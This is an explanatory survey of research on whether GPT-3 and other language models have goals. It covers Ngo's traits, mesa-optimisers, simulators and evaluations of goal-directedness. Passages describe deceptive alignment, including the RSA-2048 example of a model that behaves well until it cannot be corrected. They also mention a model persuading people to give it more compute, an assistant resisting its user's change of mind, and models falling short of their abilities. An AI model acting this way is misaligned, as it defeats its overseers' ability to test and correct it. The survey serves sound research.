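MacDermott and colleagues warned that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. As in Shah's objection, if the choice of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions. A useful test needs an outcome beyond the text. For example, a researcher could let GPT-3 choose between two endings for each fundraising letter, where the more effective ending depends on the reader. If it chose the better one 80% of the time, it would score 0.19, like the mouse. But a model that merely imitates skilled fundraisers might do equally well, so the researcher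 could not tell from the score whose goal was responsible. A low score would also be inconclusive, because the researcher might have chosen the wrong outcome, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a system may be goal-directed even when there is no evidence that it is.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard use the mouse example to argue against this whole approach. They ask what exactly the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. We can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition, and they doubt there is any general way to decide which version the mouse has.

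They also put a second mouse in the grid. If both want the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. They think looking inside the system doesn't help much, because very different internal processes can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because the experiment covered only one pair of artificial tasks and the classifier used only the raw weights, not what the networks did with an input.

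Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness can't be objective, because it describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. Most of their examples support a narrower conclusion. We can often distinguish between versions of a goal by experiment, for instance by swapping a mouse's cheese for another piece or making the mouse wait. A quantity that is too hard to calculate may also still exist, as they acknowledge in writing that absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence.

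A measurement can depend on a choice of model without being a matter of opinion. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it from the roadside or from another car, but everyone who uses the same reference point should get the same answer. Likewise, anyone who accepts the two accounts of the shelter letter will calculate a gap of 10 nats. Koch's version of Dennett already allows for this, and Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools. But physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between reference points, and nobody has one for converting between observers' lists of goals or their priors. The argument therefore counts against any claim to have found the one correct score, but it doesn't show that all verdicts about GPT-3 are arbitrary.

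Philosophers also disagree about what a successful intentional explanation would prove. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system really is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents. That argument is strongest when the best description without goals does clearly worse than one with goals. It is weaker for GPT-3, because the style account does about as well.

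Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) responded more directly in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where they cite Rajcic and Søgaard and agree that behaviour alone isn't enough. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers, to move through grids to a goal square. They also trained a small network on the model's internal activity to reconstruct roughly where the model placed itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The model may have made those mistakes while pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map, though an observer who saw only the moves might conclude that it wasn't pursuing the goal. However, some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance, and the researchers had not established that the map caused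 the moves.

In some grids, Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door, which made the key useless. The model picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suspected that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. The hypothesis that the model wanted to reach the goal square predicts most of its behaviour, but a habit learned from the training text may explain the detours better. The researchers had stated the goal in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't address the objection that nobody knows which goals to test for in a model like GPT-3.

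## Judging GPT-3 by what happens inside it

In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a model pursuing the goal could still make a wrong move because its map was wrong. Ngo had made the general point in his September 2020 essay that a system with limited time or ability can try to achieve a goal without taking the best actions for it. Dennett's approach can explain some failures by false beliefs, such as a bad map. But a chess player who knows the rules and sees the whole board may still miss a win four moves deep, and we would not conclude that the player doesn't want to win. Ngo thought that identifying the goals of such systems required a cognitive criterion, one based on how a system reaches its decisions as well as on what it does.

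A system may also behave well for the wrong reasons. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers train a model on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. A model whose goal is to reach the exit and one whose goal is to reach the arrow will behave identically in all of them. The two will behave differently only when someone puts the arrow in the middle of a larger maze.

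Deceptive alignment, which also worried Christiano, makes this harder to detect. Suppose the model's goal is to reach the arrow, but it has learned that training rewards reaching the exit. It then has a reason to head for the exit until nobody can correct it. Hubinger borrowed an illustration from Christiano in which the model keeps heading for the exit until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't produce them, so it would pass every test they could devise.

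### Whether to start with a definition or with training

The 2021 review argued that Ngo's account of goal-directedness was less useful than Dennett's for predicting what a system will do, because Ngo's focused on how the property emerges. Ngo replied in the comments that there are two kinds of prediction: predicting behaviour nobody has observed yet from how developers trained a system, and predicting what an existing system will do next from its past behaviour.

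He thought the first kind mattered more, for three reasons. There were no AGIs to observe, so any forecast about them had to start from training. Observed behaviour isn't enough to judge a system that might be deceptive. And if developers built a dangerous goal-directed system, they would need to know what had produced its goals in order to change the training.

Shimi agreed with the last point but wanted to settle the definition first. He hoped for one that researchers could check through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and could use to predict broadly how the system would behave. They could then ask which kinds of training make the property likely. Ngo answered that neither order works alone, because people have to keep revising a rough definition as they study examples. He wanted the examples to be systems that someone could build, not thought experiments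 like Blockhead, an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a table.

GPT-3 was a real system with a published training procedure, so it would have suited this back-and-forth method. But we can't tell from the procedure what kind of cognition it produced, and a cognitive criterion needs to specify what to look for.

### Searching for a high score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

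A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. Its designer did the searching. Training also searches, through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the trained network runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one developers used in training. Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, was mostly a collection of heuristics, even though it looked as if it was trying to win.

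Ngo thought the definition was a promising start but had two objections. The first was that "explicit representation" is hard to pin down, because it isn't clear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Hubinger on a similar point with a small program for solving mazes. The program contains a variable called "my_utility", which measures the length of a path, and another called "my_maximizer", which minimises whatever it is given. Someone who read only the names would expect the program to find long paths, but it finds short ones. Hubinger replied that the program's real objective is the negative of the one in the code, and that researchers need tools that show what each part does. They would need such tools for GPT-3 too, since its parameters have no names.

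Ngo's second objection was that the definition doesn't distinguish planners such as humans from "local" optimisers such as gradient descent, which only looks for small improvements to its current position. GPT-3 provides an example of this problem that Ngo didn't use. For some answers, Brown and colleagues used beam search instead of random sampling. Beam search looks through possible outputs and scores them with an explicit function, the probability that the network assigns. The network and the beam search together therefore seem to meet the definition. With ordinary sampling they don't, unless a search takes place inside the network. It would be strange if switching from sampling to beam search gave GPT-3 a goal.

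A search inside the network is at least possible. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which process the text one after another, and Hubinger thought that a deep enough network could generate possibilities in some layers and refine them in later ones. Nobody knew whether training on text would produce such a search, though Hubinger suspected that training favours simple programs and that a short search procedure is simpler than a long list of responses.

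### Ngo's six traits

Ngo proposed judging goal-directedness by six traits instead of a single test: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Each is a matter of degree. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigation system is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. In the comments, Ngo wrote that a system should count as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of the traits.

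He predicted that language models could become far more capable without acquiring any of the traits. His only other remark about them, on self-awareness, appears below. He didn't go through the traits for GPT-3, so the rest of what follows is inference from how OpenAI trained the model and how people ran it.

**Self-awareness** means understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it. Ngo suggested that a sufficiently advanced language model might have a sophisticated model of the world that "just doesn't include itself or its outputs". GPT-3 probably fits this description. Its training text was older than the model, so the text could describe earlier language models but hardly GPT-3 itself. Its outputs never changed the training text, so predicting that text didn't require learning what effects its outputs have.

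**Planning** means considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones. GPT-3 produces probabilities for only one token at a time, but it may have to anticipate later ones. Suppose a story has reached "For lunch she ate", and an article and a food come next. If the food is a sandwich with probability 0.5, a pear with 0.2, an apple with 0.2 and an omelette with 0.1, then "an" should get a probability of 0.3. To get this right, the model has to take account of the foods that might follow the article. But it needs only the probability of each food, whereas a planner would compare the foods to choose one. GPT-3 may therefore do some of what planning requires without choosing between plans.

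**Consequentialism** means choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes. Ngo thought it natural to expect this from systems rewarded according to the state of the world. GPT-3's training penalty depended only on a token that was already fixed, so the model had no outcomes of its own to value. It might still evaluate outcomes to predict what the people it imitates would do. For example, knowing which moves win would help it continue the record of a chess game between grandmasters, but in a game between beginners it should predict their blunders, even if it could find better moves.

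**Scale** is whether an agent's choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future. Ngo explained in the comments that this depends on how the agent thinks about its goal as well as on the goal itself. If he wanted to put a cup on a table and found that he first had to bring about world peace, he would give up. GPT-3's training could select only for effects within its context window. Gradient descent can strengthen computations at one position in the window because they help with predictions many tokens later. GPT-3 may therefore prepare for text hundreds of words ahead, but that wouldn't mean it cares about what happens next year.

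For Ngo, **coherence** means that the whole system works towards the single plan it judges best, which differs from the term's meaning in decision theory. He thought the system had to keep a goal "for more than a few minutes", though not forever. GPT-3's apparent aims can change completely with the next prompt. Even within a single long passage, Brown and colleagues found that the model sometimes contradicted itself or strayed from its subject. When its output does keep to one purpose, that purpose may belong to a simulated character.

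**Flexibility** is the ability to adapt plans when circumstances change, and GPT-3 appears to do best on this trait. If a user interrupts the animal-shelter letter with news that the shelter has burned down, GPT-3's next paragraph may well ask for money to rebuild it. A flexible planner would do the same, but so would a good predictor with no plan, because a person would probably continue the letter that way.

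GPT-3 probably doesn't count as goal-directed under Ngo's rule. It is flexible and may do something like planning, but there is little sign that it has the other four traits in its own right. This evidence is limited because it all comes from the model's training and behaviour, while the traits are supposed to describe cognition, which nobody had observed directly in GPT-3.

The traits also share some of the problems of Hubinger's definition. A commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that the first three traits together describe something close to an optimiser, which still needs an objective for comparing plans. Ngo answered that his version relies on the system representing the values of its choices rather than an explicit objective function, but said he didn't know how much of an improvement this was.

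### When behaviour and mechanism disagree

Mark Xu, whom Hubinger mentored, described in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) how verdicts based on behaviour can differ from those based on mechanism. He drew an analogy with finite automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time and move between a fixed number of states. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads from the current state to exactly one next state. In a nondeterministic one, a symbol may allow several next states, and the machine accepts the input if at least one route ends in an accepting state.

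Any nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same inputs, but the equivalent can be far larger. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs 21 states to accept only those strings of zeros and ones whose 20th symbol from the end is a one. Whenever it reads a one, it can either keep scanning or start counting to check that exactly 19 symbols follow. A deterministic automaton has to keep track of the last 20 symbols, which takes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states.

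Suppose someone builds the machine with a million states. Xu would call it behaviourally nondeterministic, because its behaviour is much easier to describe as that of the nondeterministic automaton. But it is mechanistically deterministic, because its parts work deterministically.

Xu applied the same distinction to goals. A system is behaviourally goal-directed if goals explain what it does better than other accounts, and mechanistically goal-directed if goals explain its internal structure. Mechanistic goal-directedness roughly requires that we can separate the system into a goal and a process that pursues it. GPT-3 could be behaviourally goal-directed without being mechanistically so. If it is given the start of a fundraising letter, "wants to persuade the reader" may be the best short explanation of the text it writes, even if the network contains only a vast number of learned patterns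 for continuing such letters. The reverse could hold if a search inside the network helped GPT-3 predict dictionary entries, since the usual style of dictionaries would explain that text without any mention of a goal.

Xu conjectured that the two usually go together, given assumptions such as complicated goals and diverse environments. Heuristics may be enough for one maze, but a system that reliably reaches difficult goals in many different settings would probably need to search. He left open how much a large enough collection of heuristics could do, which matters for GPT-3 because a network of its size can hold many of them.

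### Shimi's case for behaviour

Shimi commented that Xu's example of a maze-solver didn't quite show that one behaviour can have two mechanisms. A solver that uses heuristics and one that searches systematically may behave identically in every maze someone has tried, but they will differ in some other maze. Shimi thought that if two systems behaved the same in every possible situation, the difference inside them would be irrelevant.

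In 2020, he had argued that people care about goal-directedness because it helps them predict whether an AI will be safe and useful, which depends on what the AI does. Two systems that behave identically in every situation should therefore be equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table. He restated this view more cautiously in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, where he wrote that checking whether a system is goal-directed probably requires knowledge of its structure. Nobody can observe a system in every possible situation, so researchers have to look inside it for evidence of what it would do. He also saw value in asking what a system could have learned from its training.

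One critic of the 2020 version compared goal-directedness to anger. We want to know whether people are angry partly to predict whether they will hit us, but anger is still easiest to understand as an internal state, and people can act angry without being angry. The critic also doubted that two generally intelligent systems could behave alike in every situation without thinking in much the same way. A lookup table would have to be impossibly large to match a planner, so it is a poor basis for everyday concepts. Another critic pointed out that goals cause behaviour, and that we shouldn't define a cause by its effect just because we may care only about the effect.

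Shimi and his critics disagree less about GPT-3 than they seem to. Both would want to look inside the model, Shimi to learn how it would respond to untried prompts, and his critics to learn what kind of cognition produces its responses. Their verdicts would differ only if people knew GPT-3's complete behaviour and still disagreed about its mechanism, and nobody was close to knowing the behaviour or the mechanism.

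A comment on *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* suggested that a goal-directed system could act any way it liked for a while to deceive people. Shimi replied that it would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it. This answers the objection to the definition, since complete behaviour includes whatever the system does later, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a warning before then. Shimi also wasn't sure that people could detect deception by examining a system's structure.

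### What researchers could see in 2021, and what they can see now

In February 2021, Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that "we don't have the ability to really look inside of our models" and know whether they are searching. He was talking about neural networks in general, and he guessed that most of them weren't searching. GPT-3 was especially hard for the forum writers to examine because OpenAI let people send it prompts but didn't publish its parameters. Even someone who had the parameters could not have read plans or goals from them.

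Interpretability has improved since then. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit", meaning patterns of internal activity that correspond to those concepts, were active before the model had written the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The features for the final word were therefore influencing the words before it.

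This is good evidence for planning in a modest sense, because the researchers changed the plan and the text changed with it. It is much weaker evidence of a goal. Human poets often choose a rhyme first and write towards it, so planning rhymes would help a model predict poems well. Claude 3.5 Haiku also isn't a base model, because Anthropic had trained it further to act as an assistant. The experiment doesn't show whether the planning came from that training or from learning to predict text.

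The maps that Arghal and colleagues reconstructed from GPT-OSS-20B are closer to a representation of a goal, since they include the square that the model was supposed to reach. But GPT-OSS-20B isn't a base model either, and its goal came from the prompt. To find a goal of GPT-3's own, researchers would have to look for something inside the network that pushes its fundraising letters, dictionary entries and chess games towards the same end, and then check that removing it stops the effect.

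## The five tests of the 2021 review, and which system they are meant to judge

Researchers have to agree on what would count as a goal before they can look inside GPT-3 for one of its own. To help with this, Shimi, Campolo and Collman reviewed in 2021 what alignment researchers, philosophers and psychologists had written about goals. They picked out five topics that kept coming up and turned each into a test.

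The tests apply to definitions of goal-directedness, so nobody can run them directly on a machine. For example, a definition passes the test on generalisation if the systems it ranks as more goal-directed are also better at adapting when their surroundings change. Shimi stressed in the comments that the three of them had drawn the tests from the literature and weren't claiming that goal-directed systems must have all five properties.

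### Where the tests came from

The first test is that a definition must not count every utility function as a goal. It is based on Shah's observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The reviewers found nobody who disputed this observation, though some people disputed his conclusions. A definition can pass by admitting only some utility functions, such as simple ones, or by describing goals another way, as Ngo did by defining them in terms of a system's own concepts.

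The test on explainability is mostly Dennett's idea. The more goal-directed a system is, the better a description of its goals should predict its behavior, compared with a description of its mechanism. The physicist Max Tegmark had proposed something similar, using the example of a football match, where the ball's flight is easiest to explain by Newton's laws and the kick by the player's desire for her team to score.

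For generalisation, the reviewers could draw on more than fifty years of psychology. Psychologists contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit, which is automatic and takes little effort but goes wrong when circumstances change. The reviewers found no one who denied that a reasonably competent goal-directed system would generalise.

Far-sightedness, the timescale over which a system considers consequences, comes almost entirely from writing on AI alignment. Dennett or a neuroscientist could still count a system as goal-directed if it considers only the next moment. Alignment researchers care about longer timescales because gathering resources or deceiving its trainers helps a system only later.

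The last test concerns competence, which the reviewers divided into success and efficiency. Since a system can pursue a goal and fail, a definition should require only enough success to reveal what the goal is. But efficiency, meaning how quickly or directly a system moves towards its goal, should increase with goal-directedness. The reviewers had some doubts about the efficiency requirement because of a proposed design called a quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of actions instead of always taking the best one. If quantilisers work as intended, they would still achieve their goals, but less efficiently and with fewer harmful side effects.

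The reviewers then graded four proposals. They thought Dennett's intentional stance did well on explainability and generalisation but left open what a goal is. They preferred Kosoy's formal definition and a version of the intentional stance that uses utility functions. Kosoy's definition doesn't mention long-term consequences, the topic that matters most to arguments about AI risk. The reviewers left self-awareness out of the tests because only Ngo had required it.

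### Three things called GPT-3

The reviewers never applied their tests to GPT-3. This report applies them by turning each test into a question about a system. The questions are whether the system has a nontrivial goal, whether goals predict its behaviour better than its mechanism does, whether it keeps pursuing the goal in new circumstances, how far ahead it looks, and how efficiently it reaches the goal.

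The answers depend on what "GPT-3" refers to. It could be the bare network, which outputs probabilities, or the network with its sampling loop, which outputs text. People may also mean a simulated character, such as the person who seems to be writing a fundraising letter.

| Test | Network as forecaster | Network in its sampling loop | Simulated character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Simple candidate: match the next token | Only a goal that ranks all texts equally | Ordinary goal, such as raising money |
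| Explainability | "Wants to predict" adds little to "trained to predict" | Varies with the prompt; poor across many prompts | Often good |
| Generalisation | Disputed | No lasting goal to carry over | Often adapts as a person would |
| Far-sightedness | None needed: the text is already fixed | Affects later text, but training gave no credit for steering it | Can plan for years, until the plan leaves the window |
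| Efficiency | High | Nothing to measure it against | Depends on the character, up to the model's own limit |

We can write the forecaster's goal in one line, though it concerns the network's own output and may be the wrong kind of goal. If we attribute that goal to the network, we expect accurate probabilities. Anyone who knows how OpenAI trained GPT-3 expects those anyway, so the explanation in terms of goals has no clear advantage. The forecaster does well on efficiency because training directly reduced its prediction error. It has nothing to be far-sighted about, because training scored each prediction against text that already existed.

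When GPT-3 runs in a sampling loop, its output does affect what comes next. One forum commenter suggested that a superintelligent language model could reduce its error by persuading people to train it on more data with more computing power. GPT-3's training did not reward this, but that would change if developers trained a model on text that its own output had influenced. On the other tests, ordinary sampling fits only a utility function that ranks all texts equally, and no aim persists beyond the prompt, so GPT-3 has no lasting goal to generalise or pursue efficiently.

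A simulated character does much better on these tests. The writer of the shelter letter wants donations, which helps us predict the letter, and can adapt the appeal if the shelter burns down. The writer can also announce a five-year plan, although GPT-3 loses the plan once the text describing it falls outside the context window. Efficiency varies most, because GPT-3 can write as a shrewd fundraiser or a hopeless one.

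Much of the disagreement about GPT-3 arose because writers had different columns in mind. The LessWrong participant who compared it to a graphing calculator was thinking of a network that produces unsurprising text. When Koch wrote that a suitably prompted GPT-N would really be an agent, he was thinking of the model in character. Both could be right, because the answer to "Does GPT-3 have goals?" depends on which system is meant.

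### What would count as generalising?

The disputed cell in the table goes back to a 2021 LessWrong thread, *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*. The base objective is also called the training objective. The asker was trying to imagine GPT-3 pursuing the wrong objective, in which case it would presumably do much worse at the base objective in use than in training. But we can judge how well it does on a new prompt only if the base objective covers new prompts.

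The asker considered several versions of GPT-3's objective. It might be to predict the next word, to predict it assuming the text is typical of the internet in 2019, or to predict it assuming the text is a random draw from GPT-3's weighted training data. The asker thought the last version was closer to what OpenAI had done, and that the same logic led to a still narrower one that excluded any text GPT-3 happened not to be trained on.

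Suppose the prompt is the first half of a news report dated 2031. If the objective is to predict the next word, the best prediction is how the real report continues. If the text is supposed to be typical of 2019, the report is probably science fiction, and the best prediction is more science fiction. If the text is a draw from the training data, there is no best prediction, because the right probability for a word would be the number of times it follows this prompt in the data divided by the number of times the prompt appears, and both numbers are zero.

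One person answered that the training-data version was correct. The asker had already seen the difficulty that GPT-3 could then never be shown to be pursuing the wrong objective on a new prompt, because nothing would count as doing badly there. Another person called the whole question a mistake and proposed asking instead for GPT-3's "training story", meaning what kind of model the developers hoped to get and why they expected training to produce it rather than, for instance, a deceptive one.

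The asker later suggested keeping several reasonable versions and worrying about models that violate all of them. The asker also thought the ambiguity was a problem for anyone who expects training to produce an agent that just maximises predictive accuracy, since they would have to specify what that accuracy is measured on. The first two versions differ mainly on unusual prompts, which are the ones that matter for a test of generalisation. On everyday prompts, GPT-3 did well by either version.

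### Goals copied from someone else

Even if a simulated character passes all five tests, its goals may not belong to the model. Shah wrote, in a note he added to *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, that agents that behave in goal-directed ways because they are looking at some other agent "are not goal-directed themselves".

He explained the intuition in a comment about an AI assistant that pursues goal X while he does and switches to Y when he does. It seems wrong to say that the assistant was ever directed at X, and he expected it to lack some of the instrumental drives that a system directed at X would have, such as a drive to stop him from changing his mind.

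Not everyone accepted this. One commenter asked why "do what this other agent likes" isn't itself a goal. Another thought that if an imitator also copied whatever process led the person from X to Y, it would be about as goal-directed as the person. A later comment in the same debate listed imitators among the systems whose status was "not clear".

GPT-3 fits Shah's description in that it will argue for keeping the animal shelter open in one letter and for closing it in the next, depending on how each letter starts. But unlike Shah's assistant, GPT-3 has no real person to observe. It has only the text in its context window, and the apparent author of that text may never have existed. If GPT-3 is copying anyone's goals, it first has to infer from the text whose goals they are.

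### Simulators and their characters

Two works from 2022 turned this into an explicit distinction between the model and its characters. *Simulators*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls the model a "simulator" and the characters "simulacra". It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a person running for a bus and a rock rolling downhill. The person has the goal of catching the bus, but the laws themselves don't. Similarly, one network can produce two characters with opposite aims in the same scene, or write a villain's plan to fail because such plans usually fail in stories.

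The essay quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote soon after GPT-3's release that the model was like "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents" and suggested that those agents might be the right things to assess for agency. The essay also answers the 2020 LessWrong question about whether alignment research was relevant to GPT. It argues that much of it was, but that people had to apply concepts like goals to the right object.

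Conjecture added what the essay calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the model's own ability. The essay also notes a complication for the table's last column, which is that a single passage can contain several candidates for the agent. For example, a fictional villain wants to win, while the implied author may want the villain to lose.

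Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave experimental evidence that a network can represent the person it is imitating. He imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without labeling the authors.

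The model's articles came out in almost the right proportions, with 31% fitting an author of the first kind, 33% one of the second, and 36% only an author who believes everything. A simple classifier could identify an article's author from the network's internal activity at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, which may be close to the best possible. If each token is one statement and the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything will draw the first five statements from a single set one time in sixteen. No reader could then distinguish that author from one who believes only that set. Since a third of the authors believe everything, even an ideal reader would be wrong about 2% of articles (one in 48).

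Andreas then set the network's internal state to its average for the first kind of author, and 89% of what it generated fitted those authors. The representation of the author therefore affected the text. But he thought the model as a whole was "clearly not" an agent with something to communicate, because it didn't keep to one set of beliefs across articles.

He found a more realistic case in a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, though the model had never seen the star ratings. They could make the model write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value. Both networks were far smaller and simpler than GPT-3, so they are evidence that training on text can produce such representations but don't show how GPT-3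 works.

The distinction alone doesn't establish that GPT-3 has no goals of its own. *Simulators* describes GPT as a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", that is, if training produced a model that just predicts. Kokotajlo worried that nobody knew whether it had, and a model with a hidden goal could simulate characters too. Andreas's method can't rule out a hidden goal, since finding a representation of the author in one part of a network doesn't show what else the network contains.

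### Failing and not trying

The review's test on competence allows for systems that try and fail, but a system may also not try to do something it can do. GPT-3 was a striking example. It could do short sums, but often only after a user had shown it a few worked examples. In a 2020 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called this the quintessential alignment problem. GPT-3 imitates human writing, so the user has to find a prompt that a human writer would probably have followed with the right answer. A summary for the *Alignment Newsletter* said the difficulty was getting GPT-3 to "try".

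Wentworth's harder example was a design for a cheap fusion generator. Most purported designs are by cranks. Even a model that could work out the physics needed for a real design might produce crank physics or science fiction, because that is what usually follows the opening of such a text.

A commenter objected that this was ordinary machine learning under a grander name. The commenter said OpenAI could train the model on pairs of questions and answers, and worried that people would start to call any gap between a system and the ideal an alignment problem. Wentworth replied that a failure isn't an alignment failure if better general predictive power would fix it. By this criterion, GPT-3's inability to do long addition with any prompt was a lack of ability, while the fusion problem was an alignment failure because it would remain however well the model predicted.

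The table suggests that GPT-3 may have been trying to predict text in Wentworth's examples, rather than pursuing the user's goal. When it wrote crank physics, it may have been doing its best as a forecaster, since that was the most likely continuation.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, later found a way to measure the gap between what a model can do and what it does. Shah was one of the researchers. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

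GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

Here E[R] is the model's average result on a task, E[R₀] is the average result of acting at random, and E[R*] is what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if its result was poor.

Everitt and colleagues complained that earlier work, including the 2021 review, had often equated goal-directedness with performance. This is a little unfair to the review, which required only minimal success. But the review did expect more goal-directed systems to be more efficient, and a clumsy system may be inefficient even when it does its best.

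The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm, which falls to 0.2 cm if the model averages 16 readings. The researchers also tested each model on measuring alone, then used its errors to simulate how tall its towers should have been.

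Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough that its towers should average 17.3 cm, but they average 16.4 cm. The model beats chance by 1.4 cm instead of the expected 2.3 cm, so its score is 1.4 / 2.3, or about 0.61.

In a second task, the model learned the heights at the start and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced by random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of these with measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times per task with three, four and five blocks.

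Most of the models fell short of what they could do. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and generated a note that it should probably measure again, but did not. The length of the text didn't explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and the models' ranking was roughly the same across tasks.

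Performance didn't reliably predict the score. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its potential.

Everitt and colleagues tested only how hard models pursued a goal given in the prompt. They pointed out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing another goal. A base model like GPT-3 might also stop after one reading because it is continuing a story about a careless builder, in which case the low score would describe that character.

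*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a later compendium of criteria, divides goal-directed behaviour further, into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. For intentionality it uses a test that Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. The part of the test on purpose places a system at level 0 if it only reacts, at level 1 if it can restate a goal but is easily diverted, and at level 2 if it keeps the goal within a single context. GPT-3 would still be hard to place on this scale. Its letter-writer may stick to the shelter for a whole page, which suggests level 2, but one sentence from the user can turn the letter into a recipe, which suggests level 1.

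### What a definition is for

Kokotajlo doubted that collecting tests from the literature was the right way to start. In a comment on the review, he proposed looking instead for a definition under which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense. If no such definition exists, he wrote, "great! Those arguments are wrong then." Shah agreed that definitions should be chosen by whether they make sense of those arguments. He thought the review's section on explainability captured what people mean by goals, but doubted that we could learn much about risk from the resulting definition.

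Shimi replied that it would be very hard to prove that no definition makes the arguments work. He preferred to start from the cluster of ideas people seem to have in mind when they talk about goals, make it precise, and then check the arguments against it. If the arguments failed, he would count that as strong evidence against them, but he expected them to succeed. Kokotajlo answered that trying directly to find a concept that makes the arguments work would provide better evidence, or at least be a useful addition.

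Shimi's attempt to make the cluster precise was *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*. He imagined having access to everything a program would do in a finite set of environments. For each possible goal, he calculated four numbers:

- how complex the goal is
- how often the program reaches it, with a deduction for goals that are easy to reach by accident
- how quickly it does so compared with the best possible program
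- how closely its actions match those of a system trained to pursue that goal

A goal had to be simpler than the program itself, which excluded Shah's trivial utility functions. The last three numbers correspond to the review's tests on generalisation, efficiency and explainability, while far-sightedness was no longer included.

Wentworth first objected to the term "sufficient statistics" in the title. A sufficient statistic summarises everything in the data that bears on a question. If measurements follow a bell curve, for instance, their average and spread contain all that the data can reveal about the curve. To justify the term, Shimi would have had to show that nothing else about a program could matter to its goal-directedness, which he hadn't tried to do.

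Wentworth also thought the formulas were arbitrary. Adding the same constant to the value of every action leaves a system's preferences unchanged, but it changed Shimi's measure of explainability. Suppose we measure a mistake by dividing the value it loses by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 3 and the chosen one 1, the mistake is 2/3, or 0.67. If we add 10 to both values, it becomes 2/13, or 0.15, although the system's preferences are the same. Wentworth took this as a sign that nobody yet understood the concept well enough to measure it. He saw the numbers as proxies that would stop tracking goal-directedness once anyone optimised for them. Shimi agreed after a private conversation.

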